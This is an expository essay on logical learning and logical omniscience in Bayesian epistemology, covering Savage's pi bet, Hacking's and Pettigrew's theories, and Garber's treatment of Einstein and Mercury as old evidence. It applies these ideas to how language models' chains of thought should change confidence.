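# When Pure Computation Counts as Evidence for Reasoning AI Systems

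## How thinking can change a degree of belief

Logical learning is a change in belief that comes from deduction or calculation alone, without any new observation. A student who works through a proof learns in this way, and so does an accountant who adds up a column of figures already on the desk. The standard theory of rational belief, which represents beliefs as probabilities, cannot account for such learning because it assumes that people already know every logical consequence of what they know. Philosophers have tried to repair the theory since the 1960s. Their repairs now matter in practice because many language models write pages of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and it is not obvious how much confidence that reasoning should add.

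The usual example, from the statistician Leonard Savage in 1967, is a person who has to bet money on a remote decimal digit of π. The bettor knows the definition of π, which already fixes the digit, so there is nothing further to observe. Still, a sensible person without a computer will give each of the ten digits the same chance, and will pay up to ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is 7. Savage pointed out that complying fully with the theory of personal probability would require calculating the digit first, which is wasteful if the calculation costs more than the prize. If the bettor calculates it anyway and gets a 7, the arithmetic alone raises their confidence in 7 from one in ten to near certainty.

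Most logical learning is more ordinary. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, a 2024 review by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, describes someone who knows that today is Wednesday and knows to avoid a certain campus car park on Wednesdays, yet fails to realise that they should avoid it today. Lombrozo finds a paradox here, since the learner gains knowledge that was missing before by using only what was already in mind. Her solution is that thinking makes accessible what the mind already held in some form. That seems right as a description, but it doesn't settle how far a degree of belief should move.

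### Credences and how they change

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Bets give the number a meaning. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, the philosopher Clark Glymour (1980) describes finding the largest amount u that a person will pay for a ticket that returns u + v if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. At that price the person expects neither gain nor loss, so their credence is u/(u + v). The π bettor, who pays at most ten cents for a ticket that returns a dollar, has a credence of 0.1. Glymour adds that this measure is imperfect, because people may like or fear risk for its own sake or doubt that the other side will pay, and being offered a bet can change the belief.

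Probability theory places three conditions, its axioms, on a set of credences:

- No credence is below 0.
- Every logical truth has credence 1.
- If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

Conditionalization is a further rule, which governs how credences change over time. When a reasoner learns evidence E, its new credence in a hypothesis H should equal its old credence in H given E. This conditional credence, written P(H | E), is the credence in H and E together divided by the credence in E. The view that rational credences obey the axioms and change by conditionalization is usually called Bayesian.

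Suppose a mechanic has a credence of 0.2 that a car battery is faulty. A tester that shows red for 90 per cent of faulty batteries and 30 per cent of sound ones shows red for this battery. Before the test, the mechanic's credence in "faulty and red" was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and in "sound and red" 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The new credence in a fault is therefore 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. A faster way to get the same result is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4.

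### Why the axioms require logical omniscience

Suppose that A logically implies B. B can be true with A or without it, so by the third axiom P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). Credence in B can therefore never be lower than credence in A, and a person who is certain of A must also be certain of B. Let A be the definition of π together with the rules of arithmetic. A implies that the remote digit is 7 if it is 7, and that it is not 7 otherwise, so the only credence in 7 that fits the axioms is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The bettor's sensible credence of 0.1 violates the axioms either way. The bettor lacks what philosophers call logical omniscience, which is certainty about every logical truth and every consequence of what one knows.

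Which truths the requirement covers depends on how the second axiom is worded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists versions that cover only the tautologies of propositional logic, all logical truths, or all necessary truths. Even the weakest version is hard to satisfy. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, imagines a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to judge Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is a tautology, so the student's credence in it should be 1 from the start. But surely the student may begin unsure and grow more confident as each of the four rows of the table comes out true. The stronger versions are even harder to satisfy, because no mechanical procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth.

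The theory is also oddly asymmetric, because it lets a person be ignorant of any number of facts about the world but of no fact of logic. In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber called this asymmetry absurd in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. He argued that not knowing the least prime above one million (1,000,003) should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

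The best-known defence of the axioms is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and return exactly one dollar. For a logical truth, a single bet is enough. If Pettigrew's student has a credence of 0.9 in Peirce's law, then 90 cents is a fair price for the student to charge for a ticket that pays a dollar if the law holds. The law must hold, so the student loses ten cents in every possible case. A Dutch book exists whenever credences violate the axioms, and a converse theorem from 1955 shows that, with suitable limits on the bets, none exists when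 credences satisfy them.

Glymour thought the argument did not prove its conclusion, since a person can simply decline to bet, and he allowed only that obeying the axioms is one way among others to avoid a certain absurdity. Logical learning raises a more specific difficulty. Anyone can see the rain bettor's loss by adding 60 and 60, but only someone who has finished the truth table can see the student's, and nobody can know which side of the π bet to take until somebody has computed the digit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, if a "sure" loss means one that a person could foresee, then a credence above 0 in a necessary falsehood need not lead to a sure loss. The entry adds that a middling credence in an unsettled logical question may reflect a person's evidence better than the 0 or 1 that the axioms prescribe. Ian Hacking's weaker axioms of 1967 are based on this difference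 between losses that are certain and losses that a person could foresee. Under them, a loss is sure only if it occurs in every state of affairs that the thinker has not yet ruled out.

A newer defence of the axioms appeals to accuracy instead of money. According to this defence, for any set of credences that breaks the axioms, some other set is closer to the truth in every possible world. Pettigrew points out that this argument, like the Dutch book argument, depends on a choice about which worlds count as possible.

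### Einstein, Mercury and old evidence

Glymour's puzzle, now known as the problem of old evidence, shows that idealising reasoners as omniscient also spoils the theory's account of ordinary science. The standard case is the orbit of Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves forward about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy for more than half a century when, in 1915, Einstein showed that his new gravitational equations accounted for it. Physicists found the argument extremely persuasive, and Glymour conjectures that without it the British would not have mounted their eclipse expedition of 1919.

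Let H be Einstein's theory and E the advance of Mercury's perihelion. Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, yields the puzzle in two lines:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(E) = 1, then P(E | H) = 1, and so P(H | E) = P(H).

*On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann, 2019) shows why a known fact, for which P(E) = 1, always has a likelihood ratio of 1. P(E) is a weighted average of P(E | H) and P(E | not H), neither of which can exceed 1, so it equals 1 only when both do. A known fact can therefore never support a new theory. Copernicus argued from observations made over millennia, and Newton from laws that Kepler had already established. By this reasoning, that evidence gave their theories no support.

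Slight uncertainty about a measurement leaves room for only a small increase in credence. If P(E) is 0.99 and the theory implies E, learning E raises a prior credence of 0.2 in the theory to 0.202, much less than the increase in confidence physicists felt in 1915. Appealing to an ideal reasoner who would have thought of every theory in advance does not help either. Glymour replies that Bayesians offer their theory as an account of how good scientists reason, and good scientists do encounter new theories.

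Garber traced the problem to the assumption of logical omniscience. A logically omniscient Einstein would have seen what his equations implied for Mercury as soon as he wrote them down, so his initial credence in them would already have included the support from Mercury's orbit. The real Einstein had to work out the implication, and learning that a theory implies a known fact is logical learning. Confidence in the anomaly itself also grew partly through better calculation. Glymour notes that Urbain Le Verrier, in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb, around 1890, both calculated it by cutting short an infinite series without proving that the series converged, so the whole effect might have been a mathematical error. In 1912, Eric Doolittle reached almost the same value as Newcomb by a method that did not assume convergence.

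### What a model learns while it writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It computes probabilities for the next token from all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. At first, users had to prompt models to write one. Lombrozo retells a well-known example in which the prompt contains a sample problem about Roger, who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. Models did considerably better on new word problems when the sample answer spelled out the steps instead of just stating "11". She also reports an exchange in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, denied that 420 is 60 per cent of 700, multiplied 0.60 by 700 while explaining, and then took back its denial, though no one had corrected it.

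A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Such systems became mainstream during 2025, with large gains in hard mathematics, coding and science, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The computation in the chain seems to help the model reach its answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) treats a single pass through a model as a circuit of fixed depth, which a longer input makes wider but never deeper, so a long sequence of dependent steps has to be carried out in the chain. On two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH-500, erasing the chain before the answer lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. This does not show that the erased text was an honest record of the model's reasoning, and the paper's theorems do not assume that it was.

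Without tools, such as a search engine or a program to run, everything the model reads after the question is text it wrote itself. The only other input is the random choice among likely tokens, which is unrelated to the subject of the question. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) describes the consequence for models that diagnose a pupil's misconception in algebra from a problem and the pupil's response. If two misconceptions would produce the same response, the chain of thought adds no information about which one the pupil has, however long it runs. A new answer from the pupil could settle it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a similar bound from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

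The same mathematics, though, implies that a chain of thought adds no information about the digit of π. Information in this sense is a reduction of uncertainty, and given the definition of π, there is no uncertainty about the digit even before anyone calculates it. This is the information-theoretic form of logical omniscience. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, list it among the paradoxes of the classical theory, in which deterministic processing cannot create information, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from little more than the rules of its games. They resolve the paradox by limiting the observer's computing power. Someone with the secret seed and unlimited time can perfectly predict the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, but it looks like noise to everyone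 else. A remote digit of π is unpredictable in much the same way to a bettor calculating by hand.

So a lack of new observations limits what thinking can achieve on some questions but hardly matters on others. A model can work out what follows from the information it has, and can sometimes recall what it half remembers from training, but it cannot work out a person's birthday if it never encountered the date. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found signs of this difference. For most models, thinking before answering raised accuracy, especially on FRAMES, a test whose questions require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it did not help Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, perhaps because they had never stored the facts.

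### The reasoner and the observer

A reasoner who has worked through a deduction, whether a bettor with a pencil or a model with a chain of thought, must decide what to conclude from it. The reasoner has no outside event to conditionalize on in the ordinary way, so answering this question requires a theory of logical learning.

For an observer who has not done the deduction and sees only its output, that output is a new observation, just as a red light on a battery tester is for a mechanic. Suppose a model names the right digit of π in 80 per cent of such problems, its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong digits, and it answers 7. That answer has probability 0.8 if the digit is a 7 and about 0.022 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 36, and an observer who began at 0.1 should move to 0.8. Strictly, the starting point of 0.1 already violates the probability axioms, so the assumption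 of logical omniscience must be relaxed for the observer too, but only enough to allow uncertainty about the digit. The observer does not need an account of how the steps of the deduction support its conclusion.

The model and its reader can reasonably end up with different credences. The reader may know how often the model has erred on similar problems, which the model can't check while it writes, but may be unable to follow the steps the model has worked through. In 1915, for example, Einstein had his derivation in front of him, while a colleague who had heard only that the new equations gave the right figure for Mercury had to rely on an excellent physicist's report. The colleague had to judge how likely Einstein would have been to report the same result if the derivation contained a mistake.

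## Hacking's theory of what a thinker has not ruled out

Einstein's colleague could treat the news about Mercury as ordinary evidence, but Einstein's case requires a theory that lets people be unsure of what their own equations imply. The philosopher Ian Hacking offered one in a 1967 paper, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He kept most of probability theory but replaced logical possibility in the axioms with what is possible for a particular person at a particular time.

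### Knowledge in the examiner's sense

Hacking attaches credences to sentences, whereas many other theories attach them to sets of possible worlds. On those theories, nobody can have different credences in two logically equivalent claims, because both correspond to the same set. If the remote digit of π is in fact 7, "the digit is 7" and "1 = 1" are true in the same possible worlds. But they are different sentences, so on Hacking's theory a bettor can be certain that 1 = 1 and unsure whether the digit is 7.

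Hacking defines a sentence as possible for a person if that person does not know it to be false. He means "know" in the harsh sense that examiners use, giving no marks for an answer that a candidate could have worked out but didn't. In this sense, someone can know p, know that if p then q, and know modus ponens, the rule that lets them infer q from those premises, and still not know q because they have never put the premises together. The driver who forgets about the Wednesday car park may be in this position.

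Hacking then rewrites two of the three axioms. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, restates them in roughly this form:

- If a person knows that a sentence is true, their credence in it should be 1.
- If a person knows that two sentences are not both true, their credence that one or the other is true should equal the sum of their credences in each.

The π bettor knows that exactly one of the ten possible digits is right. The ten credences must therefore add up to 1, and 0.1 for each is acceptable. Once the bettor has calculated the digit and knows it is 7, the credence in 7 must be 1.

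Hacking described six steps from realistic knowledge up to a "divine" kind that includes every logical consequence, and he wanted to stay at the bottom. Textbook systems of propositional logic can derive every tautology from a few kinds of axiom using modus ponens alone. Even the small added requirement that anyone who knows p and knows "if p then q" must also know q would therefore mean that someone who knew those axioms knew every tautology, including those too long to write down. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, quote Hacking's warning that such conditions "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge".

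### Losses an equally informed opponent could foresee

The Dutch book argument is still an objection to these weaker axioms. Hacking answers it by redefining incoherence, so that a person's credences are incoherent only if an opponent who knows no more than that person could be sure of winning bets against them. Somebody who has already calculated the digit is sure to beat the π bettor, but only by knowing more. In the same way, somebody who has heard the result of a horse race on the radio is sure to beat somebody who hasn't, and nobody thinks the loser of that bet was irrational.

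The definition still rules out some credences. Suppose the bettor has a credence of 0.2 in each of the ten digits. The bettor will then pay two dollars for ten tickets, one on each digit, and exactly one ticket will return a dollar. An opponent can foresee the loss without calculating any part of π, because the opponent knows, as the bettor does, that there are ten digits and only one is right.

### Learning by calculation and by experiment

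These axioms govern the credences a person holds at one moment. Hacking saw that changes over time need a separate principle, conditionalization, which he called the dynamic assumption. The Dutch book argument of the time did not support it, because a bettor who learns something can withdraw the old odds and post new ones. David Lewis later argued that if a person plans to respond to evidence in any other way, an opponent can offer some bets before the evidence arrives and others afterwards that together cost the person money whatever happens.

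The dynamic assumption applies in the same way however the person gained the new knowledge. Hacking illustrated the likeness between mathematical and empirical learning with soap films and the London Underground. A soap film on a bent wire settles into a surface whose area no small change could reduce, so an experimenter can use it to solve a geometry problem that is very hard to solve on paper. On the Underground, a passenger can find out which of two routes has fewer stops by riding both or by recalling a map they have memorized. It would be odd if the two methods called for different rules of belief, since they answer the same question.

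### From sentences to worlds

Hacking's paper dealt mainly with credences at a single time. Pettigrew, who introduced the student puzzling over Peirce's law, extends the theory to learning and restates it in terms of worlds. He starts from the principle, shared by the Dutch book and accuracy arguments, that a choice is irrational if some alternative is better in every relevant world. If only the actual world were relevant, every unlucky bet would be irrational. Including every world that is possible given the true nature of things would still be too strict, because someone who has never heard that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man would then be irrational to bet as if they might be two people. Pettigrew concludes that the relevant worlds are those the person has not yet ruled out.

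In Hacking's theory, a world is personally possible for a thinker who has not ruled it out. Seeing a goat rules out the worlds with no goat there. Hearing that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup rules out the worlds in which England won, provided the listener already knows that only one team can win. Finishing a truth table for a tautology rules out the worlds in which it is false. Until a person does the relevant thinking, some of their personally possible worlds may be logically impossible, such as a world where the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes.

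The resulting norm, Personal Probabilism, requires that there be some way to assign personally possible worlds non-negative weights that add up to 1, so that the credence in any claim equals the total weight of the worlds where it is true. De Finetti proved that credences of this form, and only these, avoid every Dutch book over the chosen set of worlds. A later theorem gives a parallel result for accuracy. Both theorems hold for any set of worlds, so Pettigrew can apply them to personally possible worlds without changing the mathematics.

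Suppose a thinker has credences in three sentences, A, B and C. C is in fact "A or B", but the thinker has not yet noticed this. All eight combinations of truth values are personally possible, and any credences from 0 to 1 are acceptable, even a lower credence in C than in A. Noticing that C is "A or B" rules out four of the eight combinations. The credence in C must now be at least as high as the credence in either A or B, and no higher than their sum. If the thinker then discovers that A and B cannot both be true, three combinations remain and the credence in C must equal the sum. The ordinary laws of probability thus start to apply one at a time, as the thinker learns the logic behind them.

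### Updating on what a truth table shows

At the stage with four worlds described earlier, a thinker might have credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". The thinker is about to complete a truth table that will show whether A and B are both true. Ordinary conditionalization does not apply, because the thinker has no credence in "A and B". Pettigrew's rule for such cases is superconditioning. The thinker finds weights for the worlds that reproduce the present credences, deletes the worlds that the new information rules out, and scales up the remaining weights to add up to 1.

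In this example only one set of weights fits. The world where A and B are both true must have weight 1/4 + 2/3 − 3/4 = 1/6, and the others follow.

| A | B | A or B | Weight before | Weight after learning "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 2/12 | 0 |
| true | false | true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| false | true | true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| false | false | false | 3/12 | 3/10 |

If the table shows that A and B are both true, all three credences become 1. If it shows that they are not both true, the credence in A falls from 1/4 to 1/10, in B from 2/3 to 3/5, and in "A or B" from 3/4 to 7/10. Pettigrew proves that superconditioning is the only kind of plan that avoids both a sure loss over time and a sure loss of accuracy.

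The rule gives much less guidance at the earlier stage, when the thinker has the same three credences but has not yet noticed that C is "A or B". Many sets of weights over the eight worlds fit those credences. If all the weight already lies on the four worlds that will survive, noticing the structure of C changes no credences. But the thinker could also put 3/12 on the world where all three sentences are true, 2/12 on the world where only B and C are, 3/12 on the world where only B is, and 4/12 on the world where only C is. These weights give the same starting credences, but the discovery then raises A from 1/4 to 3/5, and B and C to 1. Both responses satisfy Pettigrew's norm. How far logical learning should move a credence depends on how plausible the impossible worlds were to begin with, and the theory leaves that to the thinker.

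With suitable weights, the theory produces the steady growth in confidence that Pettigrew describes in his student. Each world specifies the actual truth values of p and q and what each of the four rows of the table will show. Suppose the student thinks the four combinations of truth values are equally likely and gives every row an even chance of coming out true. Her credence in Peirce's law is then 1/2. When the first row comes out true, there is a 1/4 chance that this row describes the actual truth values, in which case the law holds, and a 3/4 chance that another row does, in which case the law still has an even chance of holding. Her credence rises to 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8. The next two rows raise it to 3/4 and 7/8, and the last raises it to 1. Her credences in p and q rightly stay the same throughout.

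### Whether omniscience returns

Personal Probabilism requires certainty about anything that is true in every world a thinker has not ruled out. This invites a "revenge" objection, in which the original problem recurs within the solution. If a person can fail to notice that a formula is true in all logically possible worlds, they might also fail to notice that it is true in all their personally possible ones. Pettigrew thinks the parallel is spurious. A tautology is true in every logically possible world whatever anyone does, but a sentence becomes true in every personally possible world only when the thinker's own mental activity has ruled out the worlds where it is false. He says this cannot happen without the thinker realising it.

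The student's truth table casts doubt on that. Each row eliminates some of the worlds where Peirce's law fails, and the fourth eliminates the last of them. A student who takes a break after the third row, then fills in the fourth without looking back, may have eliminated them all without noticing. Pettigrew could insist that some world where the law fails remains possible until the student notices. But then "ruled out" means little more than "recognised as false", and the norm comes close to requiring people to be certain of whatever they already recognise as true.

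Pettigrew's answer to another critic adds to the difficulty. Dogramaci worries that nobody can ever break a norm based on what seems possible to them. A student who understands a proof and still doubts its conclusion may just be someone to whom it seems possible that the conclusion is false. Dogramaci was criticizing a related theory by Robbie Williams, but Pettigrew replies in defense of his own. He says that ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate processes, so a logic teacher who has proved a simple law many times breaks the norm if some malfunction lowers their credence in it to 0.5. But if the two processes can separate in this way, a thinker can finish ruling out worlds without their credences changing to match, which is very nearly the situation in the revenge objection.

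So the reply does not fully succeed, but the requirement that returns is much less demanding than the old one. Thinkers must keep track of a finite number of possibilities that they ruled out themselves. Someone who fails to do so has been careless, unlike someone who cannot prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

Dogramaci prefers Hacking's original version, which is based on knowledge, with two amendments. First, the norms should apply to what a person is in a position to know, since otherwise anyone could escape them by refusing to believe things. Second, they should apply only to sentences that the person has considered or ought to have considered. A person is in a position to know what follows by a simple step, but not a remote theorem for which they have no proof. The first amendment therefore requires deciding which steps are simple.

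Pettigrew does not commit to an account of what it takes to rule out a world, but he sketches one. A mental process, such as a deduction or a glance out of the window, produces a set of worlds, and the process is reliable if such sets tend to contain the actual world. A person has ruled out a world if a reliable process leaves it out of the set. Reliable processes sometimes fail, so a faulty deduction could rule out the actual world. This cannot happen in Hacking's version, because nobody can know something false.

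### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers would keep the old requirement of logical omniscience and accept that everyone falls short of it. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, argues that our everyday judgments of rationality support omniscience as a standard. On his view, the logical fact itself justifies a belief about logic, whatever the believer's reasoning or experience, so everyone already has justification for every logical truth. Smithies and David Christensen both appeal to Christensen's example of Kelly, a hiker who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but does not conclude that she is in danger. This is clearly a failure of reasoning, and they argue that anyone who avoided every such failure would be logically omniscient.

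Dogramaci answers that Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, whereas most logical truths do not interest her and would only clutter her mind. Having justification for a belief permits her to hold it but does not oblige her to. This seems right, and it means that Smithies's account of justification does not by itself establish his conclusion about what a rational person must believe. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* raises a further objection, that even a thinker who never makes logical mistakes could receive evidence that their logical beliefs are irrational, and would be dogmatic to ignore it. Certainty about logic would then conflict with the duty to fit one's beliefs to the evidence.

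Pettigrew's theory can preserve part of Smithies's ideal. The theory holds that reasoning is worth doing whenever its expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes, so a thinker who could reason without either would have to do all of it and would end up logically omniscient. Observing the world would still take time and effort, so the same thinker could remain ignorant of ordinary facts. This explains why omniscience looks like an ideal for logic but not for geography, without requiring logical omniscience of anyone who has to spend time or effort on thinking.

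### How much logic a limited thinker must see

Other critics find Hacking too lenient. Skipper and Bjerring object that his theory describes thinkers with no logical ability at all, because it requires no inference, however simple. They cite Ellery Eells's 1985 point that if the opponent in a Dutch book may know no more than the bettor, then a bettor who is unaware of an incoherence is in no danger, since a suitable opponent must be unaware of it too. This applies even to the bettor who gives each of the ten possible values of a digit of π a credence of 0.2. If the bettor has never added up the ten prices, neither has an opponent who knows exactly as much. Hacking answered that the better way to get people to reason is to point out when it is worth the trouble.

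The natural remedy of requiring people to respect only obvious entailments fails, because anyone whose credences respect all the obvious entailments at once also respects the remote ones. Elga and Rayo (2021) explain why in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. A long proof consists of obvious steps, from A₁ to A₂, from A₂ to A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. A person who respects each step has a credence in A₂ at least as high as in A₁, a credence in A₃ at least as high as in A₂, and so on. Their credence in Aₙ must then be at least as high as their credence in A₁, however long the proof.

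Skipper and Bjerring avoid the difficulty by describing what a thinker could come to believe with a limited amount of reasoning. The limit is n steps, each applying one rule of inference. If B follows from A in n steps and a person's credence in A is 0.7, then some n steps of reasoning would give them a credence of at least 0.7 in B. Two inferences that each fit within the limit may together exceed it, so the chain of obvious steps no longer leads to omniscience. Skipper and Bjerring do not say which of the possible inferences a person ought to make, and they compare this to gathering evidence, where nobody has to collect everything available.

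In their model, reasoning adds sentences to an impossible world but never removes the world or lowers its probability. Given suitable rules of arithmetic, the π bettor who calculates a 7 can raise the credence in "the digit is 7" to 1, yet the credence in "the digit is 3" stays at 0.1. Finding that a claim is false ought to lower one's confidence in it. Hacking's approach avoids this problem by eliminating worlds instead of adding sentences to them.

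Elga and Rayo instead give a single thinker several sets of credences, each for use in different circumstances. For example, two people who can both spell "dreamt" try to complete a crossword entry that ends in "MT", and only one succeeds. The other can use the same information when writing an essay but not when solving the puzzle. Elga and Rayo record this in an "access table", which lists circumstances alongside the credences that guide the person in each. A competent thinker must respect the obvious logical relations among the sentences they are attending to. Different rows can include different logical relations, and no row has to include them all. Gottlob Frege, for example, understood every step of his logical system but did not see that it led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902.

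On this account, thinking means attending to one thing after another. Elga and Rayo imagine that Dr Watson is offered a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. Part of the sentence means that it is sunny, and the rest means that it is windy but not both sunny and windy. Watson gives the sentence a fair chance at first, then examines it piece by piece, conditionalizing every row of his table on what each piece reveals, until all the rows give the sentence a probability of 0 and he turns down the bet. Much like Hacking's thinker, Watson learns by eliminating possibilities, but his attention determines which eliminations he has to make. Elga and Rayo admit that their simplest rule is too demanding. Someone who is about to draw a card from a full pack and thinks of both aces and hearts would immediately have to give "an ace or a heart" a credence of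 exactly 16/52, although a reasonable person might need a moment to subtract the ace of hearts.

In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Schwarz doubts that either impossible worlds or fragments explain the underlying problem. He describes making a chess move that lets his opponent mate in two. He already knew each step of the explanation, from where the bishop could go to what he would have to do in reply. It is hard to describe an impossible situation that matches his belief that the move was safe, since he would not have denied any of those steps. He thinks fragmentation comes closer, but he knows of no version that explains why someone can put together two or three facts and not seven or eight. In his view, he failed to retrieve the information, which he had but not in a form he could act on. This objection weakens Hacking's theory as an account of how people think, but it does less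 damage to the theory's rules for updating, which apply once a person has put the facts together, however they did it.

### What a language model has ruled out

Applying Pettigrew's theory to a language model requires identifying its credences, the possibilities open to it at each moment, and the events that close them. The model's next-token probabilities are not suitable for this. The usual formula gives every token a probability above 0, so at this level the model never rules anything out. The probabilities also measure which text is likely to come next, so a false sentence can have a high probability in a story about a flat Earth.

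Another option is to look at what the model has written. When GPT-4 took back its mistaken denial about 60 per cent of 700, one could say that its multiplication had ruled out the possibility that the denial was right. This fits Hacking's examiner, who marks what is on the page. But unlike a person who has learned something, the model does not keep the result. The weights set in training do not change while it writes, so the same possibility is open again in a new conversation that does not include the multiplication. A chain of thought may also contain a correct refutation that has no effect on anything the model writes afterwards.

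A criterion based on behaviour deals with both problems. Elga and Rayo's access table suggests that a model has ruled out a possibility in a given context if its answers and choices there no longer depend on the possibility being true. Each conversation up to a given point would be one of the circumstances in the table. Experimenters can test this more thoroughly with a model than with a person, because they can run the same model with and without a derivation in its context and ask the same question in several forms. Schwarz's complaint still applies, since such a table would show where the model can use a piece of information but not why it fails to use it elsewhere. Pettigrew's sketch adds a condition of reliability, so a model that drops a possibility because of a bad argument has not ruled it out. A model that refutes a possibility in one line and relies on it in the next has not ruled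 it out either.

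## Learning that a theory implies a fact already known

Hacking's theory allows Einstein, in 1915, to be unsure whether his equations imply the advance of Mercury's perihelion, but it leaves open how finding out should change his confidence in them. Garber answered that the implication itself is the evidence. Let H be Einstein's theory, E the known fact and X the sentence "H entails E". Einstein already knows E, so E cannot change his credence in H. When he learns X, he should conditionalize on it, which makes his new credence in H equal to P(H | X).

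Mercury's orbit is still good evidence for relativity, even though nobody today becomes more confident in relativity by reading about it again. Garber separated this puzzle from the one about Einstein's change of mind. Philosophers now call them the static and dynamic problems of old evidence, respectively. For the static problem, Garber was content to say that E supports H if learning E would have raised the credence in H of someone who did not know E.

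Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, avoids such "would have" claims. On his account, something is part of a person's evidence for H if learning it once raised that person's credence in H. This makes the order of learning matter. Suppose a person's credence in H starts at 0.5 and would be 0.7 given E, 0.9 given another fact F, and 0.8 given both. E then counts for H if the person learns it before F, but against H if they learn it after F. Eells mentions a remedy from Brian Skyrms, which compares the credence that all the evidence supports with the credence that the evidence would support without E. In this example those credences are 0.8 and 0.9, so E counts against H in either order.

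### Garber's hand-held calculator

Garber first narrows the problem. The goal of what he calls global Bayesianism is to build a scientific robot with a single language that can express every hypothesis and all of mathematics. The robot's possible worlds are the logically possible ones, so it must be certain of every logical truth. The goal of local Bayesianism is only to build a tool like a hand-held calculator, into which the scientist enters the few sentences that matter to the problem at hand and a credence in each.

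In Einstein's case those sentences are H, E and X, and the calculator treats each as atomic, without using its internal structure. Einstein knows what X means and would recognise a derivation, but the calculator does not use that knowledge. The possible worlds are the eight ways of assigning true or false to the three sentences. X is false in four of them, so a credence of 0.4 in X does not expose Einstein to a Dutch book over these worlds. The worlds resemble Hacking's personal possibilities, except that the choice of problem determines them. Garber did not want to build the notion of knowledge into the axioms.

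He adds one condition to make X behave like an implication:

(K*) P(H and E and X) = P(H and X)

In other words, (K*) gives zero probability to any world where H is true, H entails E, and E is false. This is modus ponens written in terms of probability. Garber proved that a probability function can satisfy (K*) and still give every claim of implication, such as X, a value strictly between 0 and 1, even in a language with infinitely many sentences. The only exception is the claim that a tautology implies a contradiction, which gets 0.

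A further theorem covers old evidence, where P(E) = 1 and only four worlds keep any weight. Garber's example gives H and X a credence of 0.4 each. If H and X were independent, each world's weight would be a product, such as 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the world where both are true. Garber adds 0.14 to each of the worlds where H and X are both true or both false, and subtracts 0.14 from each of the other two. Shifting the weights by 0.10 in the opposite direction would be just as coherent.

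| H | X | Weights if unrelated | Garber's example | Weight moved the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| true | false | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| false | true | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| false | false | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| **P(H given X)** | | **0.40** | **0.75** | **0.15** |

Garber proved that learning X can raise the credence in H, and the same method can be used to prove that learning X can lower it or leave it unchanged. He says in a note that the credence rises exactly when X is more probable if H is true than if H is false. In his example, those probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17, a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which raises the odds on H from 2:3 to 3:1. He adds that he could not find an illuminating description of when we should always expect this condition to hold.

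Garber also explains why X needs its own credence. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested that a person who discovers an implication should set P(E | H) to 1 and then repair any resulting incoherence. Under this rule, Einstein's derivation would not change his credences, because P(E | H) is already 1 when E is old evidence.

### Whether X means "implies"

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1988) argues in *The problem of old evidence* that Garber named the missing evidence without identifying it. Modus ponens also holds if the sentence "H and E" takes the place of "H implies E", but "H and E" is not what Einstein discovered. The difficulty is worse once E is certain, because every world where E is false then has zero probability, and (K*) holds whatever sentence replaces X.

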